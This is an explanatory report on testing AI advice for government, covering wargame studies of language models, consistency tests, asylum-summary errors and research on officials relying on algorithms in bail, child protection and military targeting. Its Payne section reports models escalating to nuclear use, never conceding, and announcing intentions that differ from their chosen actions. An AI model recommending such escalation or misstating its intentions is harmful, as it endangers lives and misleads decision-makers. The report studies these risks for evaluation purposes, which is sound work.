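Advice is harder to score than a forecast because nobody sees what would have happened under the option the government rejected. Researchers have therefore used invented crises to study what models tend to recommend. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate simple simulated conflicts. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US–China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Both studies used models that are now several generations old. Jensen and colleagues also cite other work from the period in which AI did not necessarily lead to escalation.

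Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI tested seven models from 2024 on 400 scenarios about the use of force, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The scenarios left the countries blank, and filling in different countries produced 66,473 questions, each with two or three possible answers. In one scenario, a country considers occupying disputed land to force its neighbour back into talks over an old border treaty.

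The advice depended heavily on which model gave it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force least often, while Qwen2 72B and the small version of Llama 3.1 recommended it most. The advice also depended on which country the model was advising. When the only choice was between force and no force, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half of the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. The pattern largely held when the researchers used only the scenarios that all five countries shared. Changing the list of options also changed the advice. Gemini 1.5 Pro often chose force when there were two options, but mostly chose to threaten force when the researchers added that as a third.

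The researchers say these questions have no objectively correct answers, and they did not ask human experts to answer them. A strong military power may also have good reasons to act differently from a weaker one. So the results don't show which model is the best adviser, but an agency that chooses a model is also choosing its leanings on the use of force, perhaps without realising it.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, a random "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

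| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 per cent | 64 per cent | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 per cent | 29 per cent | 7 per cent (1 game) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 per cent | 36 per cent | 14 per cent (2 games) |

Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, whereas GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear option in both of its games and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats rarely worked, since opponents reduced their level of violence after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

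GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. A tester who had tried only open-ended games would have taken it for a cautious model. Its opponents made a similar mistake. In one game, Claude was close to victory a turn before the deadline and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

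These figures are a poor estimate of the chance that a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government. The models played leaders, with no official to reject their choices. Every game had a winner, which may have made concessions look like steps towards defeat. The instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so some of the reckless play followed from that description. No people played under the same rules, so we don't know whether human players would have used fewer nuclear weapons in what they knew was a game. Newer versions have replaced all three models. Still, the deadline result gives an agency a reason to test a model's crisis advice with and without time pressure, as Payne recommends.

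### Stable answers with unstable probabilities

A model's stated confidence can change a great deal while its recommendation stays the same. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) found this with a model called Jev in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* Jev reads a written case and returns a choice or score with probabilities, which other software can act on directly. The researchers collected 41,500 responses to classic psychology experiments and reworded versions of them between 30 September and 5 October 2026.

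Jev's choices were mostly good. It was asked nine trick questions 500 times each and answered correctly every time. In all 2,000 responses about a poor investment, it declined to put in more money, whether or not the investor had already spent some. When it recommended an opening price for a car buyer, the buyer's apparent race and gender made almost no difference. The largest clear gap between black and white buyers was about $12 on a car that cost nearly $30,000.

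In another experiment, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same average result. In the original human study, the share choosing certainty fell from 72 to 22 per cent when the researchers described the outcomes as losses instead of gains. Jev's share fell only from 100 to 97 per cent, but the probability it gave to the gamble rose by about 34 percentage points. In a reworded version of the task, the same change in description lowered that probability by about 11 points.

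Such shifts matter if software acts on the probability. Suppose a benefits system approves a claim automatically when the model's probability for approval is at least 80 per cent, and otherwise sends it to a caseworker. A change of wording that moves the figure from 83 to 77 per cent would send the claim to a caseworker, even though the model still favours approval.

Irrelevant numbers had a smaller effect. Jev suggested a sentence for a shoplifter after reading the total of two dice. Its average sentence was 0.3 months longer when the total was 9 than when it was 3. This bias was smaller than in the human experiment that inspired the test, where the difference among legal professionals was about 2.5 months.

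The worst failure involved a basic rule of probability, that two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. For example, an army can't be more likely to mobilise and attack than to mobilise. Jev followed this rule in all 500 responses to the well-known version of a problem that tests it, but broke it in all 500 responses to a reworded version, with an average confidence of about 95 per cent. Imperatrice and colleagues then wrote 30 more problems and collected another 15,000 responses, of which 54 per cent were wrong. In two of the problems, reversing the order of the answers changed Jev's accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent.

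Jev may have met the famous problem in its training data, though the experiment doesn't prove it. Either way, a model can do well on a familiar test and still fail on a new one. The 500 responses all answer the same question, so they measure how consistently Jev answers that question, not how well it would handle 500 different ones. Jev is also built for fast decisions, so models that reason at length before answering may well do better.

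### Time saved and errors made in asylum summaries

A language model's summary can change a decision by leaving something out, even though summarising looks safer than giving advice. The British Home Office's tool for summarising asylum interviews saved decision-makers 23 minutes per transcript in its pilot, but 45 of 203 summaries failed a later check. If both figures held generally, summarising 100 transcripts would save decision-makers about 38 hours and produce about 22 faulty summaries. Given the sample size, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 17 to 28 per cent. The pilot's failure rate of 9 per cent is well below that range, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, although a stricter standard in the later check might.

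The 23-minute saving is also overstated, because it excludes the time specialists spent checking the summaries first. If checking a summary against a 50-page transcript takes 20 minutes, most of the saving disappears. If nobody checks, omissions will be hard to spot, because a fluent summary that leaves out the claimant's account of a threat looks as complete as one that includes it. An agency should therefore count omissions separately from invented facts and record how many of each could have changed the decision, since omitting a death threat is much more likely to lead to a refusal of protection than omitting a street name.

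### A test an agency can run

An agency can learn a lot about a language model without knowing the correct decision for any of the cases it uses. The agency can take about 100 past cases, alter each in several ways, and count how often the model's recommendation changes. Some alterations should make no difference. The table gives invented results for a model that recommends whether to grant or refuse a claim.

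| Alteration | What should happen | Changed recommendations in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None: ask the same question again | No change | 2 |
| Reword the case and reverse the order of the options | No change | 9 |
| Reverse the official's stated view, from "I would grant this" to "I would refuse this" | No change | 21 |
| Remove or add one decisive fact | Change | 74 |

The 2 changes in the first row are random variation, so the wording probably accounts for most of the 9 in the second. The 21 changes in the third row are more worrying. As with the two San Francisco asylum judges, at least one answer in each conflicting pair must be wrong. The model therefore made at least 21 errors in 200 recommendations, or 10.5 per cent, and the agency has learned this without deciding any of the cases itself. The real error rate could be much higher, because a model can also give the same wrong answer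 twice.

The last row is needed because a model that refused every claim would score perfectly on the other three. Before the test, experienced officials should agree on a fact that would reverse the decision in each case, such as proof that the claimant was in another country on the date in question. Here the model failed to respond to that fact in 26 cases. The officials should then check whether it missed the fact, misunderstood it or gave it too little weight, since a clearer file might help the model notice the fact but not give it enough weight.

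The agency should use newly written versions of its cases, because published ones may be in the model's training data. It should record probabilities as well as recommendations, and count how many probabilities cross any threshold that triggers an action. It can also ask the model for the probability of an event and, in a separate conversation, for the probability that both that event and another will happen. If the second figure is higher, at least one of the two is wrong. If the model gives crisis advice, the agency should also test a version of each case with a deadline. Even if no recommendation changes in 100 cases, the true rate of change could be as high as about 3 per cent. The agency should repeat the test for each new version of the model.

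Officials should take the same test, with different people reading each version so nobody notices the alteration. Their answers will also vary with wording and with a superior's known opinion. The agency needs to know by how much before it decides that 21 changes in 100 is too many.

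## Testing officials and the tool together

A tool can be more accurate than the officials it advises and still not improve their decisions. Officials may reject its advice when it is right and accept it when it is wrong, and testing the tool and the officials separately reveals neither mistake. An agency therefore also has to measure the decisions officials make with the tool's advice.

Each piece of advice has one of four outcomes.

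| | Official follows the advice | Official rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

The names of the two errors imply causes, but counting how often officials reject correct advice or follow wrong advice doesn't show why they do it. An official who rejects correct advice may distrust machines, or may just be confident in a wrong first answer. Researchers can tell these apart by giving other officials the same advice and saying it comes from a human colleague. An official who follows wrong advice may have acted reasonably, rather than out of automation bias, if the picture was too blurred for anyone to check.

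Much advice also matches what the official already thought, so these cases don't show whether the official relied on it. A good test records the official's own answer before showing the advice, then counts the four outcomes only where the answer and the advice disagree.

### When a pair can beat both its members

Suppose a tool is right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and an official is right in 700. How much more accurate they could be together depends on how many cases both get wrong.

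| Who is right before they confer | If their mistakes are unrelated | If the official errs wherever the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 560 | 700 |
| Only the tool | 240 | 100 |
| Only the official | 140 | 0 |
| Neither | 60 | 200 |

In the last column, the official is never right when the tool is wrong, so the pair can't get more than 800 cases right. This could happen if both rely on the same faulty file. If their mistakes are unrelated, an official who always knew which answer to choose would get 560 + 240 + 140 = 940 right.

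Officials rarely know that. In the middle column, the two disagree in 380 cases, and the tool is right in 240 of them, or 63 per cent. An official who settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would get 190 of them right, and 750 cases right overall. That is better than the official's unaided 700 but worse than always following the tool. To beat the tool, the official has to pick the right side in more than 63 per cent of disagreements. To do that, the official needs some sign of which side is wrong in a given case, such as a fact missing from the tool's inputs or a test result showing that the tool fails in snow.

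### What pooled experiments found

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on many different tasks. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

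People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on recognising birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. Losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between options, as a judge or targeting officer does. Results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

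An agency that must keep an official in charge may care more about whether the official does better with the tool than without it, and in these experiments participants usually did. But most participants were not officials, and all the experiments predate the current generation of AI.

*Man and machine* (2026), a later review that covers only judicial decisions, describes a similar pattern in laboratory work. In one experiment, people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who did not, but were significantly less accurate than the algorithm. In another, participants changed their predictions in just 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

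### Judges who see a risk score

In the bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the PSA performed worse than the judge it advised. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from an interim dataset, about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. A random draw decided whether the judge saw the PSA's recommendation, which was either cash bail or release on a signature. Seeing it raised the judge's rate of agreement with the PSA from 69.9 to 75.5 per cent, a shift of about one decision in 18. It did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong about who would miss court, commit a new offence or commit a violent one.

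Random assignment let the researchers measure this change even though outcomes are missing for people who were not released, a problem called selective labels. Suppose each group contains 1,000 defendants, and the same unknown number in each would return to court if released without bail. Of these people, the judge releases 650 without advice and 630 with it. The court can count both figures because those people were released and returned. The advice has therefore caused 20 more needless bail orders, whatever the unknown total is.

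Rejecting the PSA's advice was often correct in Dane County. In the 943 cases where the judge did not see the PSA, the judge released 195 people for whom it recommended cash bail and set cash bail for 89 for whom it recommended release. Following the PSA every time would have produced more needless bail orders. The judge's unaided decisions were clearly better if a missed violent offence was given less weight than about three needless bail orders. Above that weight, the data were inconclusive about which was better.

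Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the best rule for when to show the PSA. The rule they found would show it only for defendants who had fairly high scores for missing court and reoffending, plus a flag for violence. This would have cut the error rate by about one percentage point. The advice could have a larger effect than the trial suggests, because the same judge decided both groups of cases and may have learned which factors the PSA emphasizes and applied them when it was hidden.

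In *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (NBER, 2024), Angelova and colleagues studied the reverse situation, a mid-Atlantic city where the algorithm was better than most of the judges. Between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges did no better than chance when they overrode the algorithm.

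The 10 per cent of judges who improved on the algorithm had similar experience and politics to their colleagues, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar records. The difference seems to have been in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more of the low-risk defendants who came before them next, with no detectable improvement in results.

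*Man and machine* notes that the study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people. That group is large enough to show that a person can improve on a good algorithm, but too small to build a reliable profile for selecting such people.

Officials may follow advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests that a judge who releases someone against advice is more exposed to blame if the person reoffends than one who followed the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model the same idea mathematically, with an official who treats the recommendation as the default and incurs a penalty for departing from it.

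Elections seem to make it riskier for judges to reject a tool's advice to detain. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow such advice just before the vote, then returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards. Misconduct barely changed throughout, but an agency that reports only how often its staff follow the tool would have recorded the increase as an improvement.

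Overrides can also add or remove bias. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges in Kentucky ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, so a tool meant to reform bail widened the racial gap in releases. Virginia's sentencing tool would have led to longer sentences for young people, but judges departed from it often enough to prevent some of that harm, though they also lost some of the tool's benefits.

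### Call screeners with faulty and working scores

Allegheny County's faulty hotline scores provided a rare test of how officials respond to wrong advice when nobody has told them it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the screeners caught some of the errors but still investigated more than half of the reports mistakenly labeled "mandatory". Automation bias doesn't explain all of these investigations, because some of the calls probably justified a visit whatever the score.

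The county has defended the tool by claiming that it has "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers are willing to use their own judgement (quoted in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, 2021). But the screeners investigated the mislabelled reports only nine percentage points less often than labelled reports in general, which only modestly supports such a broad claim.

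A randomised trial by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills gives the strongest evidence that a tool and child-protection staff can do better together. Teams deciding which reports to investigate saw a risk score for only some children, chosen at random. Children whose scores were shown had about 30 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries, and racial gaps in the agency's contact with families narrowed. The teams' discussion notes suggest that the score let them concentrate on the details of the report.

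That explanation fits the conditions under which combining people with a tool improves decisions. The score summarised a family's long history, which a person can't easily absorb in a short meeting, and the team judged the new allegation, which the score didn't cover. Injuries that send a child to hospital are also a more convincing outcome measure than most in this field, because they are much closer to the harm itself than removals or repeat calls are. But serious injuries are rare, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and another agency's teams might use a score differently.

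### Cadets identifying aircraft

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest experiment on how people use advice in a military task. In 2022 they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. People with a little exposure to AI were the most likely to follow its wrong advice, while those with more exposure were better calibrated. There is little evidence about people who know the most about AI, since only 25 of the 9,000 correctly answered both questions testing that knowledge.

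In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and parts of some pictures were hidden. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the suggestion was right.

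| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 77 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Changed their answer when the source was well tested | 8.5 per cent | 11.7 per cent |
| Changed their answer when the source was still in testing | 4.6 per cent | 11.4 per cent |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer (share of easier rounds with AI advice) | 3.9 per cent | 9.0 per cent |
| Did not switch when the AI was right (share of the same rounds) | 44.4 per cent | 45.1 per cent |

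The cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested source as for an untested one, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Neither group treated AI and human advice very differently. (The paper's summary tables give higher overall switching rates, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, without explaining the difference. The cadets switched less on either set of figures.)

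Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public but just as prone to algorithm aversion. The first conclusion is better supported. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. However, the public got barely half of the two-option practice questions right, so many of them were probably guessing and had good reason to take advice. The difference remains after statistical adjustment for practice scores and sex, but the groups also differed in nationality and in the year they took part.

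The 44 per cent figure for algorithm aversion is doubtful. The cadets completed 2,360 rounds. Half were of the easier kind, and 44 per cent came with AI advice, which makes about 519 easier rounds with advice, close to the 516 that the paper analyses. That total must therefore include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who kept a correct first answer seems to count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may not switch because they are confident in their first answer. The aversion figure is better read as the share of rounds in which the AI was right and the cadet had no reason, or no wish, to change.

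### Strike decisions and explanations

Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026) tested people much closer to the real decision. For *Black Box Warfare*, they built a detailed replica of an AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The participants trusted recommendations from human analysts more than those from the AI, especially when a strike threatened heavy civilian harm.

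This preference for human analysts is an error only if the AI is at least as accurate as they are. When many civilians could die and nobody has published the tool's error rate, it may be sensible caution. The preference is also evidence against the common fear that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends.

Explanations reduced the aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's advice, according to the study's abstract, which the security writer Schneier (2026) published in *AI for Military Support*. A commenter on the post who had read the paper adds that participants in the second experiment saw three pieces of source data behind each recommendation, and that the preference for human analysts then shrank. The commenter also says that men, people with conservative views and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes.

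More trust does not always mean better decisions. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and officers accept 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. They decide correctly 70 times, by accepting 60 right recommendations and rejecting 10 wrong ones. If an explanation leads them to accept 72 right and 12 wrong recommendations, they decide correctly 80 times. If it leads them to accept 64 right and 18 wrong ones, they decide correctly only 66 times. They trust the tool more in both cases. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who knew little about AI. An agency should therefore test its explanations on wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

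### Labels that made no difference

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found neither over-reliance on AI labels nor a benefit from them. In 2024 they showed 81 Australian trainee officers 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. The trainees controlled a remote gun protecting a patrol, and they had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In each clip a stranger appeared, carrying a gun or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those of image-recognition software. Neither kind of label had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision.

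Correct labels did not measurably improve the trainees' decisions, even though there was plenty of room for improvement. For the sharper version of one set of clips, the published coefficients imply that trainees decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29 per cent of the time when the stranger had a camera, so they were apparently shooting at most of the people with cameras.

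The trainees may have ignored the labels because the experimenters had warned them that labels might be wrong. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people trust their own eyes over second-hand information. But with 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. If a trainee had an even chance of deciding correctly, labels could have moved that chance by about 10 percentage points either way without the result reaching significance. The analysis also averages over clips with and without guns, so a benefit from labels in only one kind of clip would be harder to detect.

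### From an experiment to a war

The military results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks gave people different reasons to rely on the advice. The Australians could see the stranger themselves and had heard that the labels could be wrong. The West Point cadets were identifying aircraft, and their mistakes harmed nobody. The Israelis were judging strikes that might kill civilians, and most such judgements depend on intelligence that an officer can't check by looking at a screen.

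Training probably matters too. The cadets responded to how well the source had been tested, which their academy teaches them to ask about. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, so they may have thought this way before they arrived. To measure the effect of training, an army could give a course to a randomly chosen half of a group and test everyone afterwards.

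Tools also make errors far more often in experiments than they should in service. In the West Point experiment, the advice was right or wrong at random, so about half of it was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a tool was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a tool give 200 correct labels in a row may barely look at the next one. Officers using a tool that is usually right could therefore follow wrong advice more often than the cadets, whose rate was 8 per cent.

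A survey also cannot reproduce the organisation around the officer. A participant works alone through a short series of cases, without a commander who wants more targets or a rule on how much checking is enough. Reports from the war in Gaza said that Israeli operators approved some targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds, which is hard to square with strong algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues think those first reports were probably wrong, and say that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. Either way, an officer's scepticism offers little protection if orders set a low standard of proof. None of these studies put officers under the pressure of a real campaign either, a difference that experiments with varied deadlines address.

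Surveys are more useful for comparing ways of presenting advice than for predicting error rates in war. If explanations help officers reject bad recommendations in an experiment, they may well help in service too, even if the size of the effect changes. To estimate the error rate, an armed force would have to insert recommendations it knows are wrong into realistic exercises with full teams and count how many the teams accept.

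### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Evidence from actual strikes avoids this problem of realism but is much harder to interpret. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, examined US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's image recognition arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts.

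| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes, and about 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The rise in deaths per strike could be chance. With only 64 strikes in the first period, a change from 1 in 7 to slightly more than 1 in 5 is within normal variation, and a few very deadly strikes can change the average a lot.

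A before-and-after comparison can show that harm rose without showing what caused it. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be safe. The administration loosened those rules, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without AI. Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and says secrecy about which strikes used AI makes AI's role almost impossible to establish.

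Maven may still have contributed, because its purpose was to find more targets faster, and more strikes can kill more civilians even if every label is correct. An error rate per label would not measure this harm, so an agency also has to count how many decisions a tool leads officials to make.

Shabibi's account of the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi illustrates a related problem. Near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim. If Barakat is right, the tool correctly detected a vehicle and the decision was still wrong, because the detection didn't show who was inside. Such a case can't be assigned to one of the four outcomes until someone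 specifies whether the tool's advice was that a vehicle was present or that the vehicle was a threat.

A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the company's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The study's figures for Somalia show no sign that Maven reduced harm there, though harm might have risen further without it.

The answer can also depend on whose casualty count is used. According to The Intercept (2020), in February 2020 the US command for Africa admitted to only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, far below Airwars' count. A comparison based on the command's figures would have shown almost no civilian harm before or after Maven. Airwars used the same method for both periods, which makes its comparison more useful, but better local reporting after 2017 could also have raised its count.

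To isolate Maven's effect, investigators would need to compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same region and months. That comparison could still mislead, because commanders might have used Maven mainly for the harder cases. It would be fairer to give units the tool in random order and have outsiders count the harm from strikes by units that had it and units still waiting for it. Investigators could not compare past strikes until the Pentagon disclosed which ones used AI.

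## Deciding how far to rely on advice when time is short

An official with an hour to spare can check advice by making a phone call or getting a second photograph. A tight deadline leaves no time for these checks, which are often the only way to tell good advice from bad. Time pressure also worsens the official's own judgement, so ignoring the tool isn't automatically safer.

Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, measured how time pressure harms unaided judgement. People compared student ID photographs with portraits, much as a border officer compares a passport with its holder. The target time for each pair ranged from 10 seconds down to 2, and people did worse once it fell to 4 seconds.

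Relying more on a tool under a deadline can be sensible. Suppose an officer with plenty of time is right in 85 of 100 cases and a tool is right in 80. Haste cuts the officer's score to 65, but the tool's stays at 80 because it needs only a second to answer. Following the tool is now the better policy, even though the officer will follow more wrong advice. But the emergency that created the deadline may also have created conditions unlike any in which the tool has been used. If the tool's score drops to 50, following it more often is a mistake. Experiments need to measure accuracy as well as how often people follow advice, because the second measure alone can't distinguish these situations.

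### Experiments with a timer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people recruited online to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens using a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an inferior but workable one 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one the other 20 per cent. Some participants saw the AI's advice along with each puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Under time pressure, an on-screen clock counted down a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle.

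In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks. Those who saw the advice first followed poor advice (inferior or wrong) 51 per cent of the time in untimed blocks and 56 per cent in timed ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But people kept hurrying in untimed blocks that followed timed ones, which made the comparison less clear, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 316 people, each of whom worked for 20 minutes either timed or untimed. A best answer scored 1 and an inferior one 0.5.

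| | Average score, untimed | Average score, timed | Seconds per puzzle, untimed | Seconds per puzzle, timed | Poor advice followed, untimed | Poor advice followed, timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41 per cent | 59 per cent |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36 per cent | 44 per cent |

Time pressure made people who saw the advice first much more likely to follow poor advice, yet their average score barely fell. The average score of people without advice fell five times as much. Most of the advice was good, so following it under time pressure prevented more wrong answers than it caused.

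Whether people should answer first depends on whether the agency needs more decisions or fewer mistakes. At these average speeds, someone who sees the advice first finishes about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and scores about 22 points. Someone who answers first finishes about 22 puzzles and scores about 17, but loses only about 5 points on the puzzles attempted instead of 8. A clinic with a full waiting room might prefer the faster method. An officer approving strikes has no reason to want more decisions if they bring more mistakes. The choice also depends on the official. In an exploratory analysis, people prone to following poor advice scored 55 per cent on hard timed puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70 per cent when they had to answer first. More careful people gained little from answering first.

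Time pressure did more harm in an experiment where the advice was less reliable. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 online workers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than chance. Each worker answered, saw the AI's verdict and could then change the answer. The verdicts came from a simple classifier, and the researchers chose the reviews so that half of them were misclassified. One group also saw explanations by ChatGPT, which could write an equally fluent case for either verdict.

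In the timed rounds, workers earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds, and their accuracy fell slightly. In the group with ChatGPT's explanations, they became significantly worse at accepting correct verdicts and resisting wrong ones. They also took only about 20 seconds on average, leaving about 10 seconds of thinking time unused. When the researchers instead deducted money for wrong answers, workers spent 40 per cent longer on their first answer but were hardly more accurate. More time helps officials only if they have some way of using it to find the error.

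Both experiments gave lay people artificial tasks. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts on a task they do at work, estimating what percentage of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second timer and blurred after 7.5 seconds.

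The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and offset some of the harm from the timer. But in about 7 per cent of the assisted cases, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer that matched the AI's mistake. An answer counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25 per cent, the level that one DNA test requires. The timer did not make these reversals more common, but it made the errors larger. Some of the reversals may not have been caused by the AI, because experts often give different answers when they judge the same image twice, and no group repeated the task without advice.

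*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper, appears to analyse the same experiment, so it adds detail but not independent support. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), the experts' average reliance rose from 0.49 without the timer to 0.55 with it. Their preference for AI estimates that agreed with their own mistakes weakened under the timer, perhaps because they moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not it agreed with them.

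Newer work on face matching is closer to a government task. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants judged whether the faces matched, saw the answer of a simulated facial-recognition system and then judged again. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Its advice helped at every viewing time, and most at 2 seconds. Yet on average they still did worse than the system alone, and their accuracy fell when it was wrong.

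The faces disappeared before the advice appeared, so nobody could look again. These conditions are harsher than at passport control, where target times are 40 seconds or more. The system also made only two errors at each speed, so there is little evidence about wrong advice. In an earlier version with easier faces, the results were in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

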